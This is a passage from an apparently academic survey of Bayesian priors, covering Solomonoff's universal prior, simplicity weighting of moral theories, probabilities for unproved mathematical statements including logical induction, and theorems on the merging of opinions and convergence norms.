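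Another suggestion is to allow only machines that a standard reference machine can imitate with a short compiler, and perhaps to require a short compiler in the other direction too. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine. He later accepted the choice as a subjective part of a person's prior information. In 2026 Sterkenburg still describes this dependence as widely perceived to be a main challenge for the theory.

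### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates the data, his predictors' probabilities will almost surely converge on the true ones. Since all these predictors favour short programs, this looks like a proof that some preference for simplicity leads to the truth, even if we can't agree on a machine.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff prediction does not justify Occam's razor. He relies on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) that every universal prior is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian prior that gives positive weight to every "effective" hypothesis, roughly one whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. The converse also holds if a computer can approximate the weights in the same way. Choosing the machine that defines a universal prior is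 therefore the same as choosing a Bayesian prior over these hypotheses.

Any Bayesian who gives positive weight to the true hypothesis on such a list will almost surely converge on the right predictions. Suppose someone gives half her prior probability to a bizarre hypothesis that takes a million bits to state on an ordinary machine, and gives every other effective hypothesis some share of the rest. She converges too, because she hasn't ruled out the truth. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument for Occam's razor establishes only that predictors who assume an effective source do well when the source is effective.

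His 2026 chapter adds that feeding the machines bits from many random processes other than fair coin tosses yields the same class of priors. A program's weight then no longer depends only on its length, so the connection with simplicity becomes much less clear.

Any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must give most of them very little probability. At most a million hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a million or more, so nearly all the long ones must get less. But this doesn't justify Occam's razor, because the same argument works if we order the hypotheses by something other than length.

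The other reply is that we learn simple truths faster with the universal prior. Its total expected error is at most −log₂ of the weight it gives to the true hypothesis, so the error is small when that weight is large. But the person who gave half her probability to the million-bit hypothesis would also make little error if that hypothesis were true. A preference for simplicity helps us learn quickly if the world is simple in the language we chose, and we would need some other reason to expect that.

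### Neth's dilemma

Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. One of the programs in the sum searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and prints a 1 if it finds one. To calculate the probability that a sequence begins with 1, we have to know whether to include this program, and so whether the conjecture is true. The universal prior therefore presupposes the kind of mathematical knowledge that a logical prior is not supposed to require. Other researchers, however, have applied simplicity weights directly to logical sentences.

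Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually reply that we can approximate it. For example, we could run every program up to some length for a limited time. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" for such approximations. Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the defence that predictions based on different machines agree in the long run.

He uses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published against Carnap in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build an infinite sequence of bits, one bit at a time. The next bit is 1 if the prior gives a 1 there a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence because it can calculate each of these probabilities. But the prior never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

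Every usable approximation therefore rules out some computable pattern, and two approximations may rule out different ones. For example, a prior that treats all bits as fair coin tosses gives probability zero to an endless run of 0s, while another computable prior could give it probability one. In such cases, the theorem that guaranteed agreement no longer applies. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another gives zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

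People who use the exact universal prior will almost surely converge, but nobody can use it, and people who use approximations may disagree forever. We could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was designed to avoid.

A defender could say that her real credences are the exact ones and that she uses the approximation only to report them. Neth replies that a physical reasoner can probably hold only a computable prior, though he grants that this depends on what it takes to have a prior. His argument also allows that two particular approximations may well agree in practice, but someone would have to show this for that pair.

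### Are simpler moral theories more likely?

The universal prior applies to sequences of observations, and moral theories don't predict observations. We could still borrow the idea and give more credence to moral theories with shorter statements. Utilitarianism seems to do well by this standard, since "maximise total welfare" is three words long.

"Maximize welfare" is short because English has the word "welfare". Without that word, we would have to explain what makes a life go well and how to compare one person's gains with another's losses. "Violate nobody's rights" is equally short if "right" is a basic term, and "never act on people without their consent" is nearly as short if "consent" is. If we have to define consent in terms of welfare, the definition must deal with threats, deception and people too young to understand what they are agreeing to.

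If we weight theories as Solomonoff weights programs, small differences in wording would greatly change their probabilities. In a language with 1,024 equally long words, each word takes 10 bits, so defining consent in eight words instead of ten would make the consent theory about a million times more probable relative to its rivals. We can also invent a word, say "blick", for any act that satisfies a list of two hundred common-sense duties. "Always blick" is then shorter than the statement of utilitarianism, which makes a language with this word the moral equivalent of Müller's strange machine.

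Measuring simplicity in a neutral language with no moral vocabulary, such as the language of physics, would make all the familiar moral theories very long. "Maximise the number of hydrogen atoms" would be simpler than any of them, and "everything is permitted" might be simpler still. Few people would want to start out far more confident in either than in utilitarianism.

These theories might start with high priors and become less probable when we consider our moral judgments, just as a simple scientific hypothesis becomes less probable when its predictions fail. But the second person in the surgeon example gave such judgments no weight as evidence, so would have no reason to reject the theory about hydrogen.

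A better argument for simplicity is that our moral judgments probably contain mistakes. A theory with a separate clause for every awkward case can fit all our judgments, including the mistaken ones, which a theory with a few general principles can't do. This gives us a reason to distrust a theory that needs a new clause for each example, but not a way to decide which terms to treat as basic or how much to lower our credence for each extra clause.

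When scientists start with different languages, enough data may make the difference unimportant. Two people who disagree about whether "welfare" or "consent" is the more basic term have no comparable supply of moral observations, so a millionfold difference between their prior odds could last indefinitely.

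## Probabilities for mathematical statements

Anyone who could calculate the universal prior exactly would already know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. A prior over mathematical statements has to be usable by people who don't know such things. Philosophers and logicians have tried to work out which probabilities would be reasonable for these people, at first by weakening the norms of coherence and later by constructing particular priors. The most developed proposal, logical induction, sets a standard for how probabilities should change over the long run but barely constrains the starting probabilities.

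### Relaxing logical omniscience

Under Hacking's weaker norms, a person doesn't have to respect an implication until she knows about it. Haim Gaifman developed a related idea in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He required coherence only over a limited collection of sentences, and only relative to the deductions the reasoner can make. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a particular 100-digit number is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so she might start at 1/230. When she notices that the number is odd, she can double this to 1/115, and when she notices that it doesn't end in 5, she can raise it to 1/92. Each figure is reasonable given what she has noticed so far, even though arithmetic already determines the answer.

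Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), keep the full norm but treat falling short of it as a matter of degree. One measure of the shortfall is the loss that a bookmaker could guarantee, as a share of the money staked. Suppose someone gives 60% to "91 is prime" and 60% to "7 × 13 is 91". A bookmaker can sell her a $100 ticket on each for $120 in total. At most one ticket can pay, so she is sure to lose at least $20, or a sixth of her stake. If she had given 45% to "91 is prime", she would have staked $105 and been sure to lose only $5.

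This lets us compare how muddled two people are. But the only fully coherent credence in a claim that arithmetic settles is 1 or 0, so the measure doesn't help someone who hasn't done the calculation choose a starting credence. The other two approaches have the same gap. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that relaxing the rule about implications until someone proves them leaves open which probabilities to assign before then. The woman with the 100-digit number could go by how common primes are, but Goldbach's conjecture doesn't belong to any obvious class of similar cases.

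### Sampling theories at random

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) uses a random process to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. We start with the axioms of arithmetic and draw sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely, just as coin tosses produce short programs more often than long ones. We add a sentence to our theory if it is consistent with everything we have already accepted, and discard it otherwise. If we could repeat this forever, we would end up with a complete theory, which for every sentence contains either that sentence or its negation. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

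Demski's prior gives a theorem a probability of 1, because we can never accept its negation. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose each extra symbol halves the chance of drawing a sentence. We are then twice as likely to draw S as "not S", which is one symbol longer, so if nothing else affected the outcome, S would have a probability of 2/3. In a language that has a single basic symbol for "not S", the probabilities might be reversed. The prior therefore depends on a choice of language, as the universal prior does.

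Nobody can calculate this prior exactly either. To decide whether to accept a sentence, we have to know whether it contradicts the rest of the theory, and there is no limit on how long a contradiction might take to find. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that the problem is general. They work with Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and impose two conditions on a prior:

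1. Every theorem has probability 1.
2. If the axioms prove that A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.

No computer program can calculate a prior that meets both conditions. If one could, we could go through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far positive. At least one of the two options would always do this, and the program would let us find it. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent theory that includes all the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computer program can produce such a theory.

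At best, a program's successive outputs can converge to the right probability. Mercier and colleagues construct a prior that can be approximated in this way. They go down a fixed list of sentences and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case they accept its negation. This prior gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, and the probability of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can depend on the order of the list. Averaging several such priors gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

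A program like this might output 0.2 today, 0.9 after a million more steps and 0.4 after a billion. We can't tell at any stage how close the output is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only in the limit, but they usually know something about how quickly the error shrinks. We know nothing about that rate here, and Mercier and colleagues regard such a prior as useless in practice.

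### Learning from examples

Another way to find a prior is to list the properties it should have and then look for one that has them all. Marcus Hutter and three colleagues did this in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2013). They wanted a prior that never gives zero to a sentence that could be true. They also adopted a condition that Gaifman had proposed in 1964, which requires

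P(every number has property F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(the first n numbers all have F).

This seems right for Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who had somehow checked every even number should be certain of it, but Laplace's rule would never give it probability 1.

In arithmetic, however, the condition is far too strong. We can check any particular even number by calculation, so a prior that gives every theorem a probability of 1 gives 1 to each case that passes. If the conjecture is true, the first n cases together have a probability of 1 for every n, so Gaifman's condition gives the conjecture a probability of 1 too. If it is false, some case has a probability of 0, and so does the conjecture. Mercier and colleagues prove that the same happens for every statement of arithmetic. The "prior" is then a complete list of the truths of arithmetic, and the logician Alfred Tarski proved that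 no formula of arithmetic can define that list.

Garrabrant and colleagues report Will Sawin and Demski's result that no computable process can even approach a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition, is weakly coherent and avoids extreme probabilities for claims that nobody could prove or refute. Hutter's prior therefore has no computable approximation.

So if we want a prior that a computer can at least approach, we have to give something up, usually Gaifman's condition. Without it, a prior can give some weight to Goldbach's conjecture failing even if it holds for every ordinary even number. This can make sense because Peano's axioms also hold in structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and for all anyone knows, the conjecture fails for one of these.

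### Why updating on theorems can go wrong

No computable prior can agree with all the theorems of arithmetic, so we might start with one that doesn't and conditionalize on each theorem once someone proves it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* why this can fail badly.

Suppose a computable prior initially gives equal weight to the possibilities where some conjecture is true and those where it is false. The first theorem rules out 90% of the weight on "true", so the odds become 1 to 10 and the conjecture's probability drops to about 9%. The next theorem rules out 99% of the weight on "false", so the odds become 10 to 1 and the probability rises to about 91%. Another theorem rules out 99% of the remaining weight on "true", the probability returns to about 9%, and so on forever.

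These swings can continue only if the total surviving weight shrinks towards zero. In the example, about 55% of the original weight survives the first theorem, 5.5% the second and 0.55% the third. If at least 1% always survived, the swings would have to die out, because the weight on each side can only fall. But for any prior that a computer can calculate, the weight on possibilities that agree with every theorem is zero. So updating on more and more theorems does not, in general, guarantee that the probabilities will settle.

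Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about the universal prior. We could number the sentences of arithmetic, treat their truth values as a sequence of bits and condition on one more axiom each day. The joint probability of the axioms would go to zero, so the conditional probabilities might not be well-behaved.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that Bayesian updating can work on a restricted set of questions with a carefully chosen prior. Carnap's rule for the digits of pi is arguably an example, since it ignores proofs and just counts digits. Problems arise when we want one prior for everything arithmetic can express.

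### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute approach the problem through betting. Under the usual Dutch book argument, anyone a bookmaker could exploit is irrational, even if the bookmaker simply knows more mathematics. They weaken the argument by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents their theory as a way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements.

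The theory describes a market in sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A price of 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares in it for 98 cents. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of established results. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

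The bookmakers, called traders, are computer programs. Each day, a trader computes how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump from buying to selling. Without this technical restriction, some sentences could have no stable price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it at any price below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. A trader that switched abruptly at 50 cents would want to trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, there must be some price between buying and selling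 at which it does neither.

A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value its holdings, including cash, under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the assignments allowed on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount.

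Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover first lists the sentence on day 10, then by day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, and the trader has gained 50 cents for each day that has passed. The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

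A trader can profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither prove nor refute A or B separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover lists "A or B", at least one of the two sentences is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. A market that kept offering such prices would violate the criterion, even though the prover lists neither A nor B by itself.

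The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A series of prices that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce such prices for any theorem prover. Their algorithm combines all the traders into one.

The algorithm works through a list of trading programs that includes every efficient trader, considering more of them each day. It includes each program with several different budgets, and scales back a version's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. It then combines these versions into a single trader, giving each a fixed share. Programs further down the list get smaller shares so that the total stays finite.

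Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. The algorithm can approximate them, as long as the combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, for a total of no more than $1 over all time.

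If some efficient trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader would also gain without limit, because it holds a fixed share of that trader's trades and the budgets limit its losses on all other trades. But the combined trader can't gain more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

The order of the programs on the list is arbitrary, and so are their shares and budgets. Different choices give different prices, just as different reference machines give different universal priors. The definition of "efficient" is also a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit on running time would make the inductor faster but less capable, and that they chose powers of n as the limit partly for mathematical convenience.

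### Betting on the digits of pi

Consider a series of very remote digits of pi whose positions are easy to work out but which take an extremely long time to calculate. Suppose that, for each digit, the market prices the claim that it is a 7 at 30 cents, and that a tenth of the digits are 7s.

A trader can sell one share, wait until the theorem prover has settled that digit, and then sell a share in the next one. After a thousand sales it has received $300 and paid out about $100. An early run of 7s might lose it money at first, but since 7s make up only a tenth of the digits in the long run, its losses are limited while its gains keep growing. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 30 cents. It can't keep it at 5 cents either, because a trader could buy a thousand shares for $50 and collect about $100. At 10 cents, neither strategy makes a steady profit.

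A trader may also use a more specific pattern. Suppose half the digits at positions that pass some quick test are 7s. A trader could then exploit the market by buying shares only at those positions, unless the price there approached 50 cents. For the price to approach 10 cents throughout, the digits must be random relative to the market. Garrabrant and colleagues define this to mean that 7s make up a tenth of every infinite subseries that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's own prices. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition, so the 10% figure depends on an assumption about pi.

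The prices of a digit's ten possible values must also eventually add up to $1. If they added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out only $1, whatever the digit was. This trade relies only on the digit having exactly one value, so the trader doesn't need to calculate the digit, and the prices start to add up to $1 long before anyone knows it. When the prover settles a digit, the price of its true value goes to $1 and the other nine go to zero.

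Indifference over whole sequences also gives each value a probability of 1/10. If a fifth of the digits in our series were 7s, anyone who kept using that probability would lose money to a trader who bet on 7s. A logical inductor's price for a contract that pays $1 if a digit is 7 would approach 20 cents.

### What the prices do in the long run

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. Convergence rules out the endless swings that can occur when we update a computable prior on theorems.

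The limits are coherent. Every theorem has a limit of $1, every sentence the axioms refute has a limit of $0, and the limits of the other sentences obey the ordinary laws of probability. This is consistent with the theorem that no program can calculate a coherent prior over arithmetic, because no program can calculate the limits. A program can calculate the prices for any given day, but those prices are usually incoherent.

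A much simpler method can also reach the right answer for theorems in the limit. It gives every sentence a probability of 0 and changes it to 1 when someone proves the sentence. Logical induction does better because its prices can approach the right value before a proof is found. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and the only way to check its output for a given input is to run it. The first run takes a day, the second ten days, the third a hundred, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the run to finish and make a profit of at least 5 cents.

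They compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it. The theorem applies to any sequence of true and provable statements that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove.

The results on calibration come with more conditions. Ideally, 80% of the claims priced at around 80 cents would be true, but the share of true claims at a given price may never converge. For example, a list of claims could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, each with its own remote digit of pi. All the claims in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. Until someone works out a block's digit, 50 cents is a sensible price for each claim in it. Yet after a block of a billion true claims, nearly all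 the claims priced at 50 cents so far are true, and an even larger block of false claims could then reverse this. Garrabrant and colleagues can show only that if the share of true claims among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to a value near 80%.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price never converges to $0 or $1. A trader with $1 can buy one share when the price drops to 50 cents, another when it drops to 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would collect unlimited shares without spending more than $1 in total. The axioms never refute the sentence, so each share might still be worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. The price must therefore stay above some positive amount.

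That amount depends on how simple the sentence is. If κ is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence, then its limiting price is at least

C × 2^(−κ)

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the sentence. This resembles the weights in the universal prior, and changing the reference machine again changes only the constant. In the limit, a logical inductor also gives every sequence of observations at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it. The reverse isn't true. A logical inductor gives positive probability to the possibility that all the axioms of arithmetic hold together, and the universal prior doesn't.

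We can also condition the prices on a new axiom, B. If we divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B every day, the results form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. The results may make little sense on any one day. For example, if "A and B" costs 12 cents on day 17 and B costs only 1 cent, the probability of A given B comes to 1,200%, which Garrabrant and colleagues cap at 100%. Over time, traders eliminate such mistakes by profiting from them.

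It is harder to explain how a logical inductor revises its probabilities from one day to the next. When a Bayesian changes her mind, we can ask whether her likelihoods were reasonable, but a logical inductor's prices shift because a different combination of trading programs now has money to bet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in their shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that this process is not very transparent and that someone might find a more principled one.

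### No required starting point

Suppose we take a logical inductor and replace all its prices on day 23 with zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the result is still a logical inductor. More generally, if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Roughly, this is because traders can make only a limited amount of money from finitely many days of bad prices, and exploiting a market requires unlimited gains.

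A logical inductor's first probabilities could therefore come from any prior. For its first billion days, it could assign probabilities to the digits of pi on the assumption that every digit after the first million is a 3. It could give Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1% for a thousand years and 99% for the next thousand. The criterion excludes such probabilities only if they go on forever.

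The logical induction criterion also sets no deadline for prices to become reasonable. By "in a timely manner", Garrabrant and colleagues mean that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the nth price on day n stays within that margin of the right probability. That day could be a trillion years away. They describe their own algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it wastes computing power and its known guarantees on speed are poor. A faster algorithm might do better on both counts, but this criterion alone would still allow it to start from any prices.

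All logical inductors based on the same axioms agree in the limit on any sentence those axioms prove or refute. So if Goldbach's conjecture is false or provable, any disagreement about it must eventually disappear. If it is true but the axioms can't prove it, each inductor's probability for it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Two inductors may then settle on different values, and further calculation won't bring them together. This is a consequence of giving up Gaifman's condition, which would have required certainty in the conjecture because it holds for every even number greater than 2.

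Logical induction therefore doesn't supply a privileged prior over mathematical statements. It permits any finite series of starting probabilities without requiring a particular one. Its criterion applies only to an infinite series of beliefs. A person who stuck to 30% for each remote digit of pi forever would violate it, but we could never observe the violation, because we only ever see a finite number of her beliefs and she could still meet the criterion by changing her later ones.

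Someone who has to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today needs a standard for the probabilities they hold today. Mercier and colleagues think it would have to lie between full coherence and complete ignorance of logic. One possibility they raise is to drop the requirement that all theorems have a probability of 1, and to require only that a person who has learned A and that A implies B be certain of B. This is close to what Hacking wanted in 1967. Mercier and colleagues have not yet worked out whether a computable prior can meet this condition in an interesting way. Even if one can, the condition applies only after someone has noticed an implication, so it would allow almost any probability for a conjecture that nobody has connected to anything already proved.

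## Evidence, accuracy and caution as grounds for a prior

Someone who has to bet on Goldbach's conjecture today might judge priors by their results, such as agreement with other people or beliefs close to the truth. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, calls this approach to justification "telic" and finds it throughout Bayesian epistemology since Frank Ramsey's work of 1926. She proposes looking instead at the means people have for finding things out. She argues that, on her approach, no coherent credence about the unobserved is better justified than any other. Anyone who wants a prior to be justified by more than coherence therefore has a reason to judge it by its results.

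### When two people come to agree

Suppose a woman is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Her brother gives this hypothesis a probability of 1% and gives the other 99% to the coin being fair. If 300 of the first 500 tosses land heads, that result is about 23,600 times as likely on her hypothesis as it is if the coin is fair. His odds on her hypothesis rise from 1:99 to about 238:1, and the two now make nearly the same predictions. But if the coin is fair, she will never believe it is, because she gave that possibility a probability of zero.

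David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about such cases in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two priors, P and Q, over an endless series of observations. If Q gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P, a condition called absolute continuity, then someone with prior Q should be certain that their predictions will merge with those of someone with prior P as both update on the same observations. Merging means that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event, including events that involve infinitely many observations, shrinks to zero.

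If two people's priors assign zero probability to the same possibilities, both people should be certain that their opinions will merge. In the coin example, the woman's prior assigns zero to everything her brother's does, but also to some possibilities that his does not. She is therefore certain that he will come to agree with her, while he thinks there is only a 1% chance of it.

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, prove similar results for a language that combines arithmetic with statements about observations, such as "the 13th toss lands heads". Suppose the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds. A person should then be certain that her credence in each sentence of the language will approach 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Two people should also be certain that their probabilities will approach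 each other, provided they give zero to the same sentences. (For priors that arithmetic can't define, the condition is somewhat stronger.)

Gaifman and Snir regard giving probability zero to a consistent sentence as a kind of dogmatism, and prove that less dogmatic priors have to be harder to define. This fits Putnam's argument that every computable prior excludes some computable pattern.

These theorems describe what each person should expect by the standards of her own prior. Someone who is certain that all emeralds will turn blue in 2100 should also be certain that her predictions about emeralds will be right. That confidence gives the rest of us no reason to adopt her prior.

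### Belot's objection

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot argues that the theorems are a liability for Bayesians. They show that Bayesians must be certain of success at tasks where failure is typical, which he considers a kind of arrogance.

Suppose a woman watches an endless sequence of bits and wants to know whether it contains only finitely many 1s. She gives this hypothesis a probability of 1/2, divided so that every sequence with finitely many 1s gets a positive probability. She gives the other 1/2 to the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin tosses. A long enough run of 0s will raise her credence that there are only finitely many 1s above 90%. A suitable mix of 0s and 1s will then bring it below 10%, and another long run of 0s will raise it again. If the sequence continues this way forever, it contains infinitely many 1s, so the first hypothesis is false, but her credence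 in it never settles.

However many bits she has seen, the sequence could still continue in this way. As *Pride and Probability* explains, the objection's notion of typicality comes from topology, not probability. Roughly, we write an infinite list of tests, where any sequence that passes a test does so after finitely many bits. If, for each test, every finite beginning can be continued so that it passes, then the sequences that pass all the tests are typical. Here, the nth test is that her credence has gone above 90% and then below 10% at least n times. Failure is therefore typical, but the theorem requires her to give it probability zero.

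One reply is to reject the theorem's assumption of countable additivity. This assumption extends the ordinary rule for adding probabilities to infinite lists of exclusive possibilities, so that the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, argues that Belot's objection has no force against Bayesians who don't accept countable additivity as a requirement of rationality, because they may doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth.

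Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object to the standard of typicality itself. The same kind of list can test whether the proportion of heads in a series of tosses has gone above 99% and then below 1% at least n times. Any finite series has a continuation that passes, so in a typical series, in this sense, the proportion of heads never settles. A person who based her credences on this standard would be immodest, because she would have to be extremely confident that the proportion won't approach 50% or any other value.

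This seems like a good reason not to treat topological typicality as a guide to what will happen. But the woman's certainty of success still comes from her prior, so she can't use it to defend that prior against someone who expects her to fail.

### Agreement that comes too late

Suppose a company can save $1 million by using an algorithm that works only if some unproved conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the company loses $20 million. The expected gain is positive only if the probability that the conjecture is false is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A manager who puts that probability at 1% expects to gain $790,000, and one who puts it at 10% expects to lose $1.1 million. The two managers would agree if someone proved or refuted the conjecture, but they have to decide this year.

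Gaifman and Snir's theorem doesn't show that people with different priors over mathematical claims will eventually agree, because it covers only priors that already give every true statement of arithmetic a probability of 1. Such priors leave no uncertainty about conjectures in arithmetic. Logical inductors do eventually agree about whatever their axioms prove or refute, but nothing guarantees how soon.

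The difficulty with moral theories is more basic. In the surgeon example, one person trusts moral intuitions and the other is sceptical of them. Suppose the first thinks people will recoil from killing the patient with probability 90% if utilitarianism is false and 9% if it is true. The sceptic thinks the probability is 90% either way. Both start with a credence of 50% in utilitarianism. After people recoil in two separate cases, the first person gives a probability of about 89% to the same reaction in the next case, and the sceptic gives 90%. Their predictions are now almost the same, but the first person's credence in utilitarianism has fallen to about 1%, while the sceptic's is still 50%.

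This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers predictions about what people will observe. Gaifman and Snir's theorem also covers the hypotheses behind the observations, but only if evidence would eventually distinguish the possible worlds. The sceptic thinks people's reactions could be the same whether or not utilitarianism is true.

### Working backwards from posteriors

Lin treats convergence as a requirement rather than a theorem. He compares Conditionalization to a seesaw because it connects priors to posteriors, so a restriction on either also restricts the other.

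His main example assumes that if any raven isn't black, a scientist who kept looking would eventually find one. The norm is that her credence in the right answer must approach 1 as she sees more ravens. Let p be her prior probability that all ravens are black, and p₁, p₂, ... the probabilities that the first exception is the first raven, the second, and so on. After n black ravens, her credence that all are black is

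p / (1 − (p₁ + ... + pₙ))

Her credence that all ravens are black can approach 1 only if p is positive and p and all the other probabilities add up to 1. Suppose p is 0.4 and the probabilities for the exceptions add up to only 0.4. The missing 0.2 is confidence that there is an exception somewhere, but it is not assigned to any particular place. As she sees more black ravens, her credence then approaches 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, rather than 1.

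So Lin's norm supports countable additivity in this case. A Bayesian who rejects countable additivity here to avoid Belot's objection can't also satisfy the norm.

The norm doesn't select one prior, though. The scientist may start with a credence of 1% or 99% that all ravens are black. She may also start at 1% and put the other 99% on the first exception being in the second trillion ravens. Her credence would still be 1% after a trillion black ravens but would reach 100% after two trillion, so the norm permits this prior too. The same is true of Goldbach's conjecture, because checking every even number in turn would eventually find any counterexample. Someone who is certain that any counterexample is above 10^100 satisfies the norm, although she has learned nothing from the cases computers have checked.

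Sometimes a convergence norm demands more. Suppose a statistician wants to estimate an unknown curve from noisy data without assuming that it has a particular shape, such as a straight line. Lin requires her credence to have a high probability of concentrating around the true curve, whichever it is, once she has enough data. He cites a 1998 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman about priors over curves made of flat steps. The simplest model has one step, and each later model halves the intervals, which doubles the number of steps. If the prior is countably additive and spreads over the whole of each model, the norm requires the probability of the model with 2^k steps to fall faster than 1/2^k as k grows, and even faster than 1/k!. For k = 10, 1/2^k is about one in a thousand and 1/k! is about one in 3.6 million.

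Lin considers this the best hope for a Bayesian justification of Occam's razor in such problems. Coherence alone allows the probabilities to fall much more slowly, and a preference for even priors would favour that. The theorem gives a reason to favour simple models without assuming that the world is simple, but it limits only how the probabilities fall as the models become more and more complex. If we multiplied the weights of the first thousand models by any positive numbers and rescaled the total to 1, her credence would still concentrate around the true curve. Lin himself says such norms narrow the pool of permissible priors.

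The usual objection to appeals to the long run is that we will be dead by then. Lin replies that philosophers learn from other unrealistic cases, such as a brain in a vat that has the experiences of an ordinary person. If all ravens are black and someone has seen an enormous number of them, her credence that all are black ought to be high. Conditionalization connects this judgment about an imaginary situation to what she should believe now.

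Lin also considers someone whose prior already violates one of these norms. If she changes it without new evidence, she violates Conditionalization. He answers that the norms describe an ideal, and that none automatically takes priority once someone has fallen short of it.

The argument works for ravens because nearly everyone agrees which observations would settle the question. Someone who trusts moral intuitions could say that a hundred intuitive reactions against utilitarianism should make anyone reject it, but a sceptic would disagree about that imaginary case too.

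### Scoring credences

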